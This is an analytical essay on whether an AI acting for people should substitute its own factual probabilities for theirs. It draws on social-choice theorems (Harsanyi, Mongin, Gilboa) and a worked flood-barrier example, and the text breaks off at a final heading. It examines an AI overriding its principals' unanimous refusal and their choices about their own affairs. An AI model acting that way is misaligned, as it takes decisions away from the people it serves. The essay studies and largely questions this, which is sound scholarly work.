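# Replacing People's Factual Beliefs with an AI's Own When It Acts for Them

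## What the proposal says and where it came from

Belief replacement is the proposal that an AI acting for people should take only their values from them and use its own estimates for all factual questions, such as how likely a flood is, whether a drug works, or what each possible action would lead to. The people an AI acts for are its principals, and its own probabilities for facts and consequences are its world model. The alternative is for the AI to adopt its principals' beliefs along with their values, even when those beliefs are mistaken.

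Much of this is ordinary. Someone who calls a plumber wants the leak stopped, and mostly doesn't want the plumber to rely on the customer's theory of where it is. But the plumber can say they disagree, and the customer can still tell them not to open the wall. This is harder when an AI acts for many people who disagree with each other as well as with the AI, because there is no single customer to ask. Economists studied such groups well before anyone raised the question about AI, and the AI writers borrowed one of their theorems.

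### Utility and expected utility

A utility function assigns each outcome a number that represents how much a person values it. The numbers come from the person's choices between gambles. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) explains the method with a person who likes bananas most, coconuts least, and strawberries somewhere in between. The banana gets a 1 and the coconut gets a 0. If the person would just as soon have a strawberry for certain as a coin toss between a banana and a coconut, the strawberry gets 0.5. If they would give up the strawberry for even a slim chance of a banana, with a coconut otherwise, the strawberry's number is much closer to 0.

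The expected utility of an option is the utility of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, all added up. On the standard theory a rational person prefers whichever option has the highest total. Two separate things go into that total, the utilities and the probabilities, and belief replacement leaves the utilities alone and swaps the probabilities. (Whether anyone can really pull the two apart is another matter. One objection, from 2007, is that people's goals already have beliefs built into them.)

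### The flood barrier

Ana and Ben live by a river. A barrier would lower each person's utility by 10 units and would prevent any flood. Without it, a flood would lower Ana's utility by 100 units and Ben's by 20. The example assumes that a unit means the same for both of them, which is a lot to assume about real people.

Ana puts the chance of a flood at 5%. Her expected loss without the barrier is 5% of 100, or 5 units, which is less than the 10 she would pay for it. Ben puts the chance at 40%, but he would lose only 20 units in a flood, so his expected loss is 8, which is also less than 10, and both of them oppose the barrier.

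Now an AI acts for them, and the chance is 25% according to its world model. At that probability, Ana's expected loss is 25 and Ben's is 5, for a total of 30, while the barrier costs 20 in total. An AI that adds up its principals' utilities and uses its own probabilities builds the barrier, even though both of them have said no.

If the AI puts the chance of a flood at *p*, the two people's combined expected loss is 100*p* + 20*p*, or 120*p*. This equals the cost of 20 when *p* is one in six, about 16.7%, so the AI builds only if its estimate is higher than that.

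There is also a middle course, which is to average the principals' beliefs and bring in no outside estimate at all.

| Whose beliefs | Chance of flood | Expected loss without barrier (Ana + Ben) | Cost of barrier | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's own | 5% for Ana, 40% for Ben | 5 + 8 = 13 | 20 | Don't build |
| Averaged | 22.5% for both | 22.5 + 4.5 = 27 | 20 | Build |
| The AI's | 25% for both | 25 + 5 = 30 | 20 | Build |

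In the averaging row, a unanimous no becomes a yes, even though no new information has come in. This happens because averaging combines Ben's high probability with Ana's high stakes, a combination that neither of them has. The result also depends on how one averages. Putting two-thirds of the weight on Ana's belief gives an average of exactly one in six. Averaging the odds geometrically, another respectable method, gives a little under 16%, and no barrier. Someone still has to pick the formula, and that choice decides the case here, so averaging is less modest than it may look.

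Even if Ben accepted the AI's 25%, he would still oppose the barrier, because he would be paying 10 to avoid an expected loss of 5. Ana would support it if she thought the chance was above 10%, but Ben would only do so above 50%. So when the AI builds the barrier, it corrects their factual beliefs and also makes a judgment that isn't about facts, which is that Ana's expected gain of 15 outweighs Ben's expected loss of 5.

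If the AI's 25% estimate is right, building saves the two of them 10 units on average. If Ana was right, the AI has spent 20 units to avoid an expected loss of 6. Small errors near the break-even point do little harm (at a true 15%, building wastes only 2 units), so the case for replacing people's beliefs depends on the AI usually being on the correct side of that point and rarely being far off when it is on the wrong side.

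### Harsanyi's theorem

The AI broke the ex ante Pareto principle when it built the barrier. Under this principle, if everyone prefers one option to another, each by their own beliefs, the group should prefer it too. "Ex ante" means before the uncertainty resolves. Mongin and Pivato (2018) contrast this with the ex post version, which uses people's preferences once the uncertainty is over. The two versions can give different results for Ana and Ben. Ex ante, both reject the barrier. Ex post, both would wish they had it if the flood came (10 is better than 100, and better than 20), and both would be glad to have kept their money if it didn't. They agree about what to do today and about which choice would be better for them in each outcome, but they disagree about the chance of a flood.

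In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), the economist John Harsanyi used the ex ante Pareto principle to derive the form of a group's utility function. If every individual maximises expected utility, the group's preferences also follow expected utility theory, and the group obeys the principle, then the group's utility function must be a weighted sum of the individuals' utility functions.

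Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's version of the argument for a sum needs only two people and a coin. Ana and Ben might each win a prize. In the first lottery, heads gives both of them their prizes and tails gives them nothing. In the second, heads gives Ana her prize and tails gives Ben his. Each has an even chance of winning in either lottery, so neither cares which one they are in, and by the Pareto principle the two lotteries must be equally good for the group. If "no prizes" counts as zero, the first lottery is worth half the value of both prizes together, and the second is worth half the value of Ana's prize alone plus half the value of Ben's alone. Those are equal, so the value of both prizes together is the sum of their separate values.

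The theorem does not fix the weights, and people have disagreed about what it means. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, notes that Amartya Sen and others objected to Harsanyi's use of the theorem as an argument for utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the greatest total well-being. Their objection was that numbers derived from choices between gambles might not measure well-being at all.

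The coin, though, is the part that matters for belief replacement. If Ben thinks it is bent and lands heads nine times in ten, then the lottery that pays both or neither gives him a 90% chance of his prize and the other gives him 10%. He is no longer indifferent, so the argument cannot continue. Harsanyi's setting rules out such disagreement about the odds from the start, because it assumes that risks have known, objective probabilities, as Pivato and Tchouante (2022) explain in a lecture on the theorem.

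Often no such odds are available. *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (2022) gives the example of a war or a financial crisis in 2060, where it isn't clear that an objective probability exists. Leonard Savage's 1954 framework deals with this by giving each person their own probabilities, which may reasonably differ. Economists treat that framework as standard, but according to Mongin and Pivato, Harsanyi's theorem does not carry over to it well. If Ana and Ben shared a single probability and both still opposed the barrier, the sum of their utilities would also be lower with it. Because their probabilities differ, the sum at 25% is higher with the barrier, even though both of them reject it. Economists call agreement like theirs, which rests on conflicting beliefs and values, spurious unanimity.

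Belief replacement avoids this problem by using the AI's probability for everyone. This provides the shared probability that the theorem requires, so people's utilities can be added together again. But it violates the ex ante Pareto principle in its plain form, because the AI will sometimes do what all its principals oppose.

### Fred and the diamond

The idea entered AI writing through a different source, Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), an early essay on what a very powerful AI should be built to do. It starts with a man called Fred and two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky calls what Fred asks for his decision, and what he wants in the deeper sense his volition. Giving Fred box A would follow his decision but not fulfill his volition.

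Yudkowsky gives several reasons for thinking that box A is no help to Fred. Fred will be disappointed when he opens it and will predictably wish he had taken the other one. He wanted "the box containing the diamond" and picked A only because of a guess. If he had known where the diamond was, he would have picked B.

These are good reasons, and in Fred's case they all point the same way. They don't transfer to the flood barrier nearly as well. The helper in the diamond story *knows* where the diamond is; the AI by the river has a probability of 25%. By its own estimate, three times out of four there will be no flood, and Ana and Ben will look back and wish that they had kept their money. If they had known the one relevant fact, whether the flood was coming, then three times out of four they would have been right to refuse. So the arguments from disappointment and regret mostly favour leaving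 the barrier unbuilt. To get the AI's answer one has to ask what Ana and Ben would want if they held the AI's *probabilities*, and that is a different question from what they would want if they knew the truth. (And even then, Ben says no.)

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is Yudkowsky's proposal for doing with all of humanity what the helper does with Fred. The AI would work out what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they want to be, and had grown up further together, and it would act where those wishes agree. Belief replacement is roughly the "knew more" part alone, applied to the utility functions people have now.

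CEV also handles disagreement differently. The AI acts where people's extrapolated wishes cohere, taking into account how strong and settled those wishes are. Yudkowsky wanted it to require more agreement to bring about a specific outcome than to prevent one. Since an informed Ana wants the barrier and an informed Ben doesn't, it isn't obvious that CEV would build it, whereas adding up their utilities at 25% clearly favors building it.

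Yudkowsky's essay warns of the moral hazard in claiming to know what other people really want. Yudkowsky tells humans not to extrapolate a friend's wishes past the point where the friend would readily agree. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". Yudkowsky applies this rule to humans, whose guesses about each other are unreliable and who are too fond of interfering with other people for those people's own good, but does not extend it to a genie. On this view, a genie that explains why a wish is dangerous, is told to stop talking back, and then grants the wish has killed Fred rather than helped him. Yudkowsky does limit the AI in another way. When the extrapolation becomes too chaotic to predict, a young AI should leave the problem pending, call a programmer or shut down safely rather than guess.

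Cases like Fred's, in which someone would rather have known a fact before choosing, became the standard way to explain the idea. In Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later entry on a reference site about AI alignment, a friend asks for orange juice from a refrigerator that has only lemonade, so you bring the lemonade. The entry also replaces "knew more" with a much stronger condition, that people knew *everything the AI knew*. It addresses disagreements about facts with an example of two scientists whose figures for the mass of an electron differ by a factor of a million. Each would hate to see the other's figure programmed into an AI, and a compromise would please neither. They could still agree to have the AI reason from the evidence by the rules of probability, with a preference for simple explanations, and accept the result. The entry concedes that this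 is easier to agree on before the AI has produced an answer.

### The LessWrong exchange of 2013

Alex Mennen (2013) posted *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* on LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and AI, on 5 January 2013. Mennen argued that a Friendly AI (the term then for an AI with goals that are good for humanity) should maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities, because any other rule could lead it to a choice that is bad for every member of the population. The post's three axioms are that every person and the AI maximise expected utility, that the AI prefers A to B whenever every person does, and that there is at least one pair of options on which everyone has the same strict preference. Mennen also concluded that adding a separate term for equality to the AI's utility function risks producing an AI that does something humanity unanimously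 opposes.

One commenter replied that nobody has to like a theorem's conclusion, but that anyone who doesn't should be asked which premise they would drop. Another pointed out that people don't maximise expected utility. Someone answered that an extrapolation phase would presumably come first and give them rational preferences, which means the theorem would apply to people only after the AI had revised their preferences.

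The same move was then applied to beliefs. Wei Dai, a frequent writer on decision theory at the site, asked whether Mennen had looked at the more recent papers on combining preferences, which had many more negative results than positive ones. Those papers deal with cases where people's probabilities differ. The reply in the thread, a compact statement of belief replacement, was that subjective uncertainty didn't seem particularly relevant to a Friendly AI, since the AI could estimate probabilities more accurately than everyone else. The second axiom could then refer to what everyone would want if they knew the probabilities as well as the AI did.

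This half-sentence revision substantially changes the axiom. In the original post, Mennen argues for the axiom on the grounds that it is a little ridiculous to claim that every member of a group prefers A to B but the group doesn't. Under the revised version, every member can say they prefer A to B and the AI can still choose B. Perhaps it should, but Mennen's argument no longer supports the axiom. Neither does the warning about an AI that does what everyone opposes, because the AI in Ana and Ben's case now does that.

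Dai did not press the point. Dai answered "I'm not sure" and said it probably depended on what priors really are and whether people have common ones. Dai thought it quite possible that the newer results weren't relevant to a Friendly AI after all.

A prior is the probability that someone assigns before looking at the evidence. If Ana and Ben started from the same prior and reason correctly, they differ only because they have seen different evidence. An AI that shares their prior and has seen all the evidence holds the view that each of them would reach after seeing it too, so replacing their beliefs only saves them from having to read it. If their priors differ, they could study everything the AI has studied, make no mistakes, and still reach different probabilities. In that case, "what they would want if they knew the probabilities" has no single meaning, and the AI's 25% comes from its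 own, third prior.

Another commenter objected to the word "accurate", arguing that an accurate probability estimate is a bit of an oxymoron outside a narrow class of physical systems whose symmetry fixes the odds, such as a die that bounces enough times.

That seems too strong for floods. Floods recur, so we can check an AI's calibration, meaning how closely its stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If it gave a 25% chance to each of a thousand possible floods on different rivers, and about 250 happened, those estimates were well calibrated. But two well-calibrated forecasters can still give different chances for the same flood, because one of them knows more. For the financial crisis of 2060, there is no long run of similar cases to check against. Someone can still prefer the AI's estimate there, but calling it "more accurate than everyone else" rests on the hope that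 its record on other questions carries over.

### Telling people instead

The AI could instead tell Ana and Ben what it thinks and let them decide again. Yudkowsky's list of things one could do for Fred already includes both approaches. One could advise him to ask for box B, or open the boxes and let him look. One could also just hand him box B, or quietly move the diamond into box A. Fred may get the diamond in all four cases, but he chooses again with the new information only in the first two.

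With the barrier, the two approaches can lead to different outcomes even if everyone believes the AI. Suppose Ana and Ben both accept the AI's estimate of 25%. Ana now wants the barrier and Ben doesn't, but they can bargain. If Ana takes over 8 of Ben's 10 units, she pays 18 to avoid an expected loss of 25, and he pays 2 to avoid an expected loss of 5, so both agree to build it. If the AI simply builds the barrier, Ben pays 10 units for something that is worth 5 to him by the AI's own estimate.

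Telling people also lets them answer back. Ben's 40% might come from years of watching a particular culvert fill up, which the AI has never heard about. Belief replacement still allows the AI to treat Ben's worry as evidence, and a good world model would adjust its estimate accordingly, but Ben's belief has no authority beyond that. If Ana and Ben still say no after hearing the 25% and the reasons for it, an AI that replaces their beliefs builds anyway, while an AI that only informs them leaves the river as it is.

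Informing people can take a very long time. Telling Fred about box B takes a few seconds, but Yudkowsky also imagines a Fred who is a hunter-gatherer from islands where nobody has heard of AI, and who is asked what the code of a Friendly AI should look like. Teaching this Fred enough to answer would take years. Different courses of study would also lead him to different answers, and today's Fred might not recognise any of the people he could become.

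## Theorems on combining many people's utilities with one set of beliefs

A rule that keeps the ex ante Pareto principle would avoid overruling Ana and Ben. In the 1970s, economists looked for such a rule that also gives the group a single utility function and a single set of probabilities. They found that when people differ in both beliefs and values, every rule of this kind follows one member of the group.

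### Why no rule respects every unanimous preference

Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs*, considered groups whose probabilities depend only on their members' probabilities and whose values depend only on their members' values. They also required the group to hold any belief that all its members share, to maximise expected utility, and never to choose one option when everybody prefers another. They proved that such a group can form its beliefs only by adopting those of one fixed member, a dictator.

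Philippe Mongin proved a related theorem in 1995 that drops the requirement to combine beliefs and values separately. An observer forms a preference on the group's behalf, and must be as coherent as the individuals are, which means maximising expected utility with some probabilities and some utility function. The observer must also obey the Pareto principle. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) restates the result in words. The weak version of the principle requires the observer to follow only strict preferences that everyone shares, and this forces the observer to copy either one person's probabilities or one person's utilities. The strong version also requires the observer to side with anyone who has a strict preference when nobody has the opposite preference, and no coherent preference can satisfy it.

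To see why in the river example, suppose a builder offers Ana a small wall that would protect only her house and cost her alone 10 units. She puts the chance of a flood at 5%, so she expects to lose 5 units without the wall, and she turns it down. Ben is indifferent because the wall doesn't affect him. Under the strong principle, the group must turn it down too. Only Ana's utility is at stake, so the weight the group gives her makes no difference (as long as it isn't zero), and the group turns the wall down only if its own probability of a flood is below 10%.

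The builder then offers Ben a wall of his own for 7 units. At 40% he expects to lose 8 without it, so he wants it, and Ana doesn't mind. To agree with Ben, the group needs a probability above 35%, but to agree with Ana it needs one below 10%, so it can't agree with both. Changing the prices makes the conflict sharper. Ana would accept her wall at any price under 5 and refuse it at any price over 5, so the group has to put the probability of a flood at exactly 5% to agree with her every time, and at exactly 40% to agree with Ben.

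The weak principle doesn't apply to these walls because one neighbour is always indifferent. But if the builder adds a tiny gift for that neighbour, both strictly prefer the same option, so the principle applies. The only remaining way to avoid the problem is to give one neighbour a weight of zero. If the group ignores Ben's utility, his wall stops mattering and the group's preferences become Ana's.

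An AI that uses 25% makes neither principal a dictator, but it overrules both, even though each wall affects only its owner. It builds Ana's wall because it expects her to lose 25 units without one, and it refuses Ben's because it expects him to lose only 5.

In their obituary *Philippe Mongin (1950-2020)*, Baccelli and Pivato (2020) call the theorem his most celebrated result in this field. They note that it cast doubt on economists' routine practice of judging institutions such as financial markets by whether everyone prefers them in advance.

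### Agreement for opposite reasons

Mongin says most writers respond by keeping the coherence requirement and dropping the Pareto principle. He thought this was too hasty, because they still had to explain why a group should be coherent in the way a rational individual is. So he gave an argument against the Pareto principle that doesn't depend on coherence, and illustrated it with an example about a bridge.

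A poor country, L, shares a river with a fast-growing neighbour, T. One group in L expects a bridge across it to bring in so many people, products and techniques from T that the old way of life will disappear, and is eager for that to happen. Everyone else loves the old way of life and expects the bridge to bring only a little convenience, because they think L is too small for T's businessmen to bother with. An international organisation will build the bridge as soon as the people of L agree, and they do.

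Mongin claims that this agreement doesn't count in favor of the bridge. An observer should have a reason for ranking the bridge above no bridge, and a bare preference isn't one, so the observer has to look at why people want the bridge. In L, their reasons contradict each other. This can happen even when everyone is rational. Mongin shows that, in Savage's framework, whenever two people have different probabilities and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways, there are infinitely many choices on which they agree for opposite reasons.

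He adds that spurious unanimity does not commit the observer to the opposite choice either. The people of L have given no good reason to build the bridge or to leave it unbuilt. By the same argument, Ana and Ben lose their veto over the flood barrier, but it doesn't follow that the AI should build it.

The AI decides to build by using its own estimate of 25%, which Mongin's observer may not do. Mongin assumes that the observer is "non-creative" and works only from the individuals' preferences and their reasons. He uses this premise to conclude that nothing follows when the reasons conflict. The premise doesn't hold for an AI that uses its own view of the river. Such an AI may have good grounds for overruling Ana and Ben, but those grounds have to come from the quality of its estimate.

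Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) give the example of a duel in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*. Two gentlemen agree to fight at dawn, and either could still back out. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0, and losing (fatally) at −5, so fighting is worthwhile for him if he thinks his chance of winning is above five in six, about 83%. Each thinks his own chance is at least 85%, so both prefer to fight, though they can't both be right about the odds. Gilboa and colleagues are as careful as Mongin, arguing only that society shouldn't use the men's agreement to justify the duel, not that the duel shouldn't happen.

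In the duel, one man will gain 1 and the other will lose 5, whoever wins, so the total is −4 at every probability. A planner who counts the two men equally can therefore reject the duel without any opinion on who is the better shot. With the barrier, the answer depends on whether the chance of a flood is above one in six, so the planner has to take a position on how likely a flood is.

Ana and Ben's agreement is also less spurious than it looks. Both think a flood is less likely than not, and both like a dry year with no barrier best and a flood with no barrier least. They differ only in degree. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, proposed a test for spurious agreement. A unanimous preference counts only if there is some belief that, if everyone held it, would give each of them that preference. Their reason is that beliefs, unlike tastes, can be wrong,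 and when people's beliefs are incompatible, at least one person may be mistaken.

The duel fails this test because no single belief gives both men a better than five-in-six chance. Ana and Ben's refusal of the barrier passes, because both would still refuse it if they agreed that the chance of a flood was 5%, or any other figure under 10%. By this standard their refusal is a genuine preference, and an AI that builds the barrier anyway is overruling it.

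The test can't serve as a complete rule for a planner who wants one probability for everything. Ana's refusal of her own wall and Ben's wish for his both pass, because each choice involves only one person, so the original contradiction returns.

Those private walls are a problem for Mongin's argument too. In L, the two groups' reasons conflict. When Ana turns down a wall that concerns only her, nobody's reasons conflict with hers, because Ben's indifference doesn't depend on his opinion of the river. Conflicting reasons may therefore explain why the AI can set aside a joint refusal of the barrier, but not why it can set aside Ana's refusal of her own wall.

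If spurious unanimity really has no authority, correcting people's beliefs solves only part of the problem, because people can agree for opposite reasons even when they share the same beliefs. In a variant of the bridge story, Mongin removes all the uncertainty. Everyone in L knows that the bridge will end the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. The cynics welcome the first effect and dislike the second, because they think comfortable people will demand a say in politics. The sentimentalists feel the reverse. Each group thinks the effect it likes outweighs the one it dislikes, so everyone supports the bridge, again for opposite reasons. An AI that corrected everybody's beliefs would have nothing to correct here, so it would add up the utilities and build the bridge.

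### Averaging people's beliefs

Gilboa and colleagues repaired the Pareto principle by restricting it to options that depend on events whose probabilities everyone agrees on. If all the members are indifferent between two such options, the group must be indifferent too. The rule doesn't apply to the duel or the barrier, because people disagree about the odds.

This rule implies that the group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem, and that its probabilities must be a weighted combination of its members' probabilities, with weights that add up to one.

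The proof starts from events that everyone puts at 50%. Suppose Ana and Ben both think the mayor has an even chance of re-election. Then neither cares whether a prize depends on the mayor winning or on the mayor losing. The group can't care either, so its probability must also be 50%. The proof then extends from events like these to all others.

Weights of three-sevenths on Ana and four-sevenths on Ben give exactly 25%, so the AI's estimate for the flood is acceptable. The theorem also allows an estimate of 60%, which is higher than either of theirs, because it does not require the weights to be positive. Weights of minus four-sevenths on Ana and eleven-sevenths on Ben produce that figure. Gilboa and colleagues mention, but don't spell out, further conditions that rule this out by making the combination a true average.

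Even then, the AI's 25% passes largely by luck, because the same weights have to work for every event. Suppose Ana puts the chance of a wildfire at 20% and Ben puts it at 6%. The weights that give 25% for the flood give 12% for the fire. If the AI puts the chance of a fire at 10%, it breaks the rule, even though 10% is between Ana's figure and Ben's. With only two principals, an AI that forms its own beliefs will almost never match an average of theirs on every event. A larger group with more varied opinions makes a match easier, but it might require giving nearly all the weight to a handful of people.

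The rule is strictest where people agree. If every principal puts the probability of some danger at 1%, every average of their estimates is 1%, so the AI has to use 1% too. It can never correct a mistake that everyone makes, even though an outside view is arguably most useful for such mistakes.

Gilboa and colleagues had a political reason for wanting a positive result. They feared that if combining everyone's preferences were impossible, a ruling party might feel excused from trying to represent anyone except its own voters.

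Averaging also gives different results depending on whether the group averages before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose the group weights Ana and Ben equally and so puts the chance of a flood at 22.5%. A river gauge then gives a reading that is four times as likely if a flood is coming. If Ana and Ben each update first, Ana goes from 5% to about 17% and Ben from 40% to about 73%, which averages to 45%. If the group updates its own 22.5% directly, it gets 54%.

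*Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich, 2021) solves this by combining beliefs geometrically. With equal weights, that means multiplying Ana's odds by Ben's and taking the square root. The group then starts at about 16% and reaches about 43% in either order. Dietrich proved that, among continuous methods that minimally respect unanimity, only combining values linearly and beliefs geometrically keeps a group rational both at a given moment and as evidence comes in. For a single yes-or-no question, a geometric average also stays between the lowest and highest estimates, so it gives an AI whose own estimate is 60% no more room to go outside that range than an ordinary average does.

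The deeper objection is that the right probability can lie outside the range of people's answers. Mongin shows this with an urn that holds many black balls and a few white ones, say one in ten. Two people each draw a ball, look at it and put it back, without seeing each other's. An observer who sees neither ball then asks each of them how likely it is that the total number of white balls drawn is even. Someone who drew a white ball knows the total is even only if the other person also drew white, so they answer 10%. If both people answer 10%, any average is 10% too. But the observer knows that only someone who drew white would give that answer, so the total must be two and the right probability is 100%.

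Pivato and Tchouante raise a similar objection to Gilboa and colleagues in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*. In their example, two people and a planner have each seen different evidence, and all three give an event a 75% chance. Any two of the three pieces of evidence together prove that the event won't happen. Restricted Pareto still requires the planner to follow the preferences that the two people hold based on the 75% estimate. Pivato and Tchouante add that a planner who knew people's beliefs well enough to apply the rule would already know enough to pool the evidence.

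These examples support having an AI treat its principals' beliefs as evidence, since it can then correctly reach a conclusion that none of them holds. They don't show that the AI has to act on that conclusion without consulting them. As Mongin points out, if each person at the urn hears the other's answer, both work out that there are two white balls. They then agree with the observer, who has no need to overrule them.

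### When people have ranges instead of single numbers

Few people have an exact probability for a flood. In *Robust Social Decisions*, Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2016) represent each person's beliefs as the set of probabilities that person finds plausible. A person firmly prefers one policy to another only if it has higher expected utility under every probability in the set.

In their example, France considers a 10–50% chance of 4°C of warming plausible under a European climate policy, while Britain considers 40–60% plausible. If the European Commission must respect every firm preference that the two governments share, it may use only the probabilities that both find plausible. These run from 40% to 50%, a narrower range than either government's.

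If Ana finds anything from 5% to 30% plausible and Ben anything from 20% to 60%, an AI's estimate of 25% falls within both ranges. Ana's expected loss without the barrier now runs from 5 to 30 units, and Ben's from 4 to 12. The barrier costs each of them 10 units, so neither has a firm preference any more, and the AI would not be overriding a unanimous objection. People who admit that they are unsure leave an outside adviser more room to use its own estimate without overriding their firm preferences.

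If the ranges don't overlap, the planner must ignore somebody completely or break the principle. Even one person with an exact probability, if given any weight at all, determines the probability for the whole group. If Ana insists on exactly 5%, the AI has to use 5% or leave her out. If everyone has an exact probability and they all differ, the result is again a dictatorship, in which only one person's preferences count.

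For these cases, Danan and colleagues use a weaker principle, which covers only choices where everyone has the same tastes about the possible outcomes, such as a choice between two evacuation routes when everyone cares only about getting out. The planner may then use any weighted average of probabilities that somebody finds plausible. The Commission can therefore use any probability from 10% to 60%. This still works if France narrows its range to 10–30% and it no longer overlaps with Britain's.

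A planner can also decline to choose a single probability. Brunnermeier and colleagues proposed in 2014 that a planner should prefer one policy to another only if it is better under every weighted average of people's beliefs. This rule rejects the duel, because the total is −4 under all of them. It does not settle whether to build the barrier, which costs 20 units, because the group's expected loss without it is 6 units at Ana's 5% and 48 at Ben's 40%.

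Mudekereza (2025), in *Robust Social Planning*, extends that proposal to a planner who worries that people's beliefs are distorted, the same worry that motivates belief replacement. The planner may use any set of averages of people's beliefs, but under the common-taste principle ends up choosing one individual's belief and never a mixture. The intuition is that a mixture is a statistical artefact with less support than any of the views that went into it. In Ana and Ben's case, the planner would settle on 5% or 40%. The planner can't choose an outside estimate, even when distrusting everybody's beliefs.

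*When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (Nakamura, 2026) makes the full principle look even harder to satisfy. It lets people find some probabilities more plausible than others, whereas Danan and colleagues only sort them into plausible and implausible. Overlapping ranges are then no longer enough, and the planner has to ignore someone unless there is a probability that everyone considers *most* plausible. If Ana's best guess were 20% and Ben's 21%, with nearly identical doubts on either side, one of them would still get a weight of zero.

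Unanimity can be spurious even when people share the same range of plausible probabilities. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, study a principle for people who haven't made up their minds. In their example, two politicians both find any probability from 20% to 80% plausible, and neither firmly rejects a reform. But when the planner adds up their utilities with equal weights, the status quo is better at every probability in that range. This is spurious unanimity because the politicians have doubts about rejecting the reform at different probabilities. Kurata and Nakamura again limit the principle to choices on which people's tastes agree. A companion paper, *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026), describes the belief rules that follow from a weakened version of the principle. For every combination of one plausible belief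 from each person, society's set must contain a belief that respects that combination.

### Treating values and facts as separate problems

All the repairs so far use one principle to settle both how to add up utilities and whose beliefs to use. Pivato and Tchouante object that choosing social beliefs is an epistemic problem while choosing a social utility function is an ethical one, and they see no reason why one theorem should solve both. In the version of their paper published in 2024, they give each problem its own principle.

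To combine utilities, Pivato and Tchouante need events whose odds people agree on even when they disagree about nearly everything else. Ana and Ben have very different expectations about how high the river will rise. But if those expectations are spread smoothly over the possible heights, both will give close to a 50% chance that the tenth decimal digit of the peak height is even. The later the digit, the more closely they agree. The mathematician Henri Poincaré used this idea in 1912 to explain why people can reasonably assign odds to a roulette wheel without knowing exactly how it works. Pivato and Tchouante call it almost-objective uncertainty, and they use such events as the coin flip that Harsanyi's argument needs.

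Their principle, almost-objective Pareto, covers only choices that depend on such events. If everyone prefers one option as the odds converge, the planner must not end up with the opposite preference. Under some technical conditions, a planner satisfies this exactly when the social utility function is a weighted sum of individual ones, whatever the planner believes about floods. Some of the weights can be zero, so the result alone doesn't guarantee that everyone's utility counts.

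For beliefs, they use a different principle, dichotomous Pareto. It covers choices with only two possible outcomes, where everyone, including the planner, agrees on which outcome is better. If every individual prefers the same option because they think it is more likely to bring the better outcome, the planner must prefer it too. When each person has exact probabilities, the planner's probabilities must be a weighted average of theirs. When people have sets of probabilities, the planner's set must lie within the set of weighted averages of theirs. The principle doesn't limit the planner's utility function.

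A planner can adopt either principle without the other. Belief replacement means accepting almost-objective Pareto and rejecting dichotomous Pareto. In the evacuation example, everyone has the same goal of getting out, and everyone thinks the north road is the better bet. An AI that sends them south because of its own forecast violates dichotomous Pareto. The AI could still be right, as the urn example shows, because the principle forces a planner to average people's beliefs even when their pooled evidence supports the opposite conclusion.

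Pivato and Tchouante also give a simpler way to free the planner's beliefs, by changing one detail of restricted Pareto. Gilboa and colleagues' version applies when all the individuals agree on the odds. If the planner must agree too, the theorem still requires a weighted sum of utilities, but the planner's beliefs no longer have to depend on anyone else's. An AI that puts a danger at 30% when all its principals put it at 1% could then use 30%. This looks a little too convenient, because the AI can escape a unanimous preference just by disagreeing with the beliefs behind it. Pivato and Tchouante prefer almost-objective Pareto for a different reason, which is that giving people different private evidence can't create false agreement about the far-off digits.

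These results still leave Ana without a say over her own wall. *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences* (Mori, 2026) starts from the condition that society should defer to a person whenever only that person's outcomes are at stake, as with Ana's wall. When the odds are known, this makes society's utility a weighted sum of people's utilities, each counting only what that person wants for themselves. When beliefs differ, a planner with a single probability can't meet the condition in its simple form, because deferring to both Ana and Ben about their own walls would again require contradictory probabilities. Under Mori's modified condition, society's belief must be a combination of individual beliefs with weights that add up to one, so protecting people's control over their own affairs also ties the planner to their beliefs.

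### Which results leave room for an outside estimate

The table shows what the main principles imply for a planner who gives the flood a probability of 25% or 60%, when Ana gives it exactly 5% and Ben gives it exactly 40%. The averaging rows assume positive weights.

| Principle | Unanimous preferences that bind the planner | Beliefs the planner may use | 25% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ex ante Pareto | All of them | One person's | No | No |
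| Restricted Pareto | Those that depend on odds everyone agrees on | A weighted average | Yes | No |
| Common-taste or dichotomous Pareto | Those where everyone agrees on how good the outcomes are | Weighted averages | Yes | No |
| Restricted Pareto, if the planner must also agree on the odds | Those that depend on odds the planner accepts too | Any | Yes | Yes |
| Almost-objective Pareto | Those that depend on coin-like events | Any | Yes | Yes |

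Each "yes" for 25% in the averaging rows applies only to the flood. An AI can use its own probabilities for everything only under one of the last two rows.

An older position, which Mongin calls the ex post school, gives the same freedom. It keeps only the ex post version of the Pareto principle. Its members use that principle to work out the group's utility function, but they don't settle which probabilities to combine with that function. At most, they suggest that the observer should take all relevant information into account, which Mongin finds reasonable but rather vague. He adds that this information can include people's own beliefs, as it does in the urn example.

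The theorems that let a planner use an outside belief put almost no limit on what that belief is. A planner who took the chance of a flood from a horoscope would satisfy almost-objective Pareto as well as one who used a good hydrological model. Preferring the AI's 25% to Ana's 5% requires evidence that the AI predicts floods better, which these theorems don't provide.

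## What people who disagree would choose before building a shared machine

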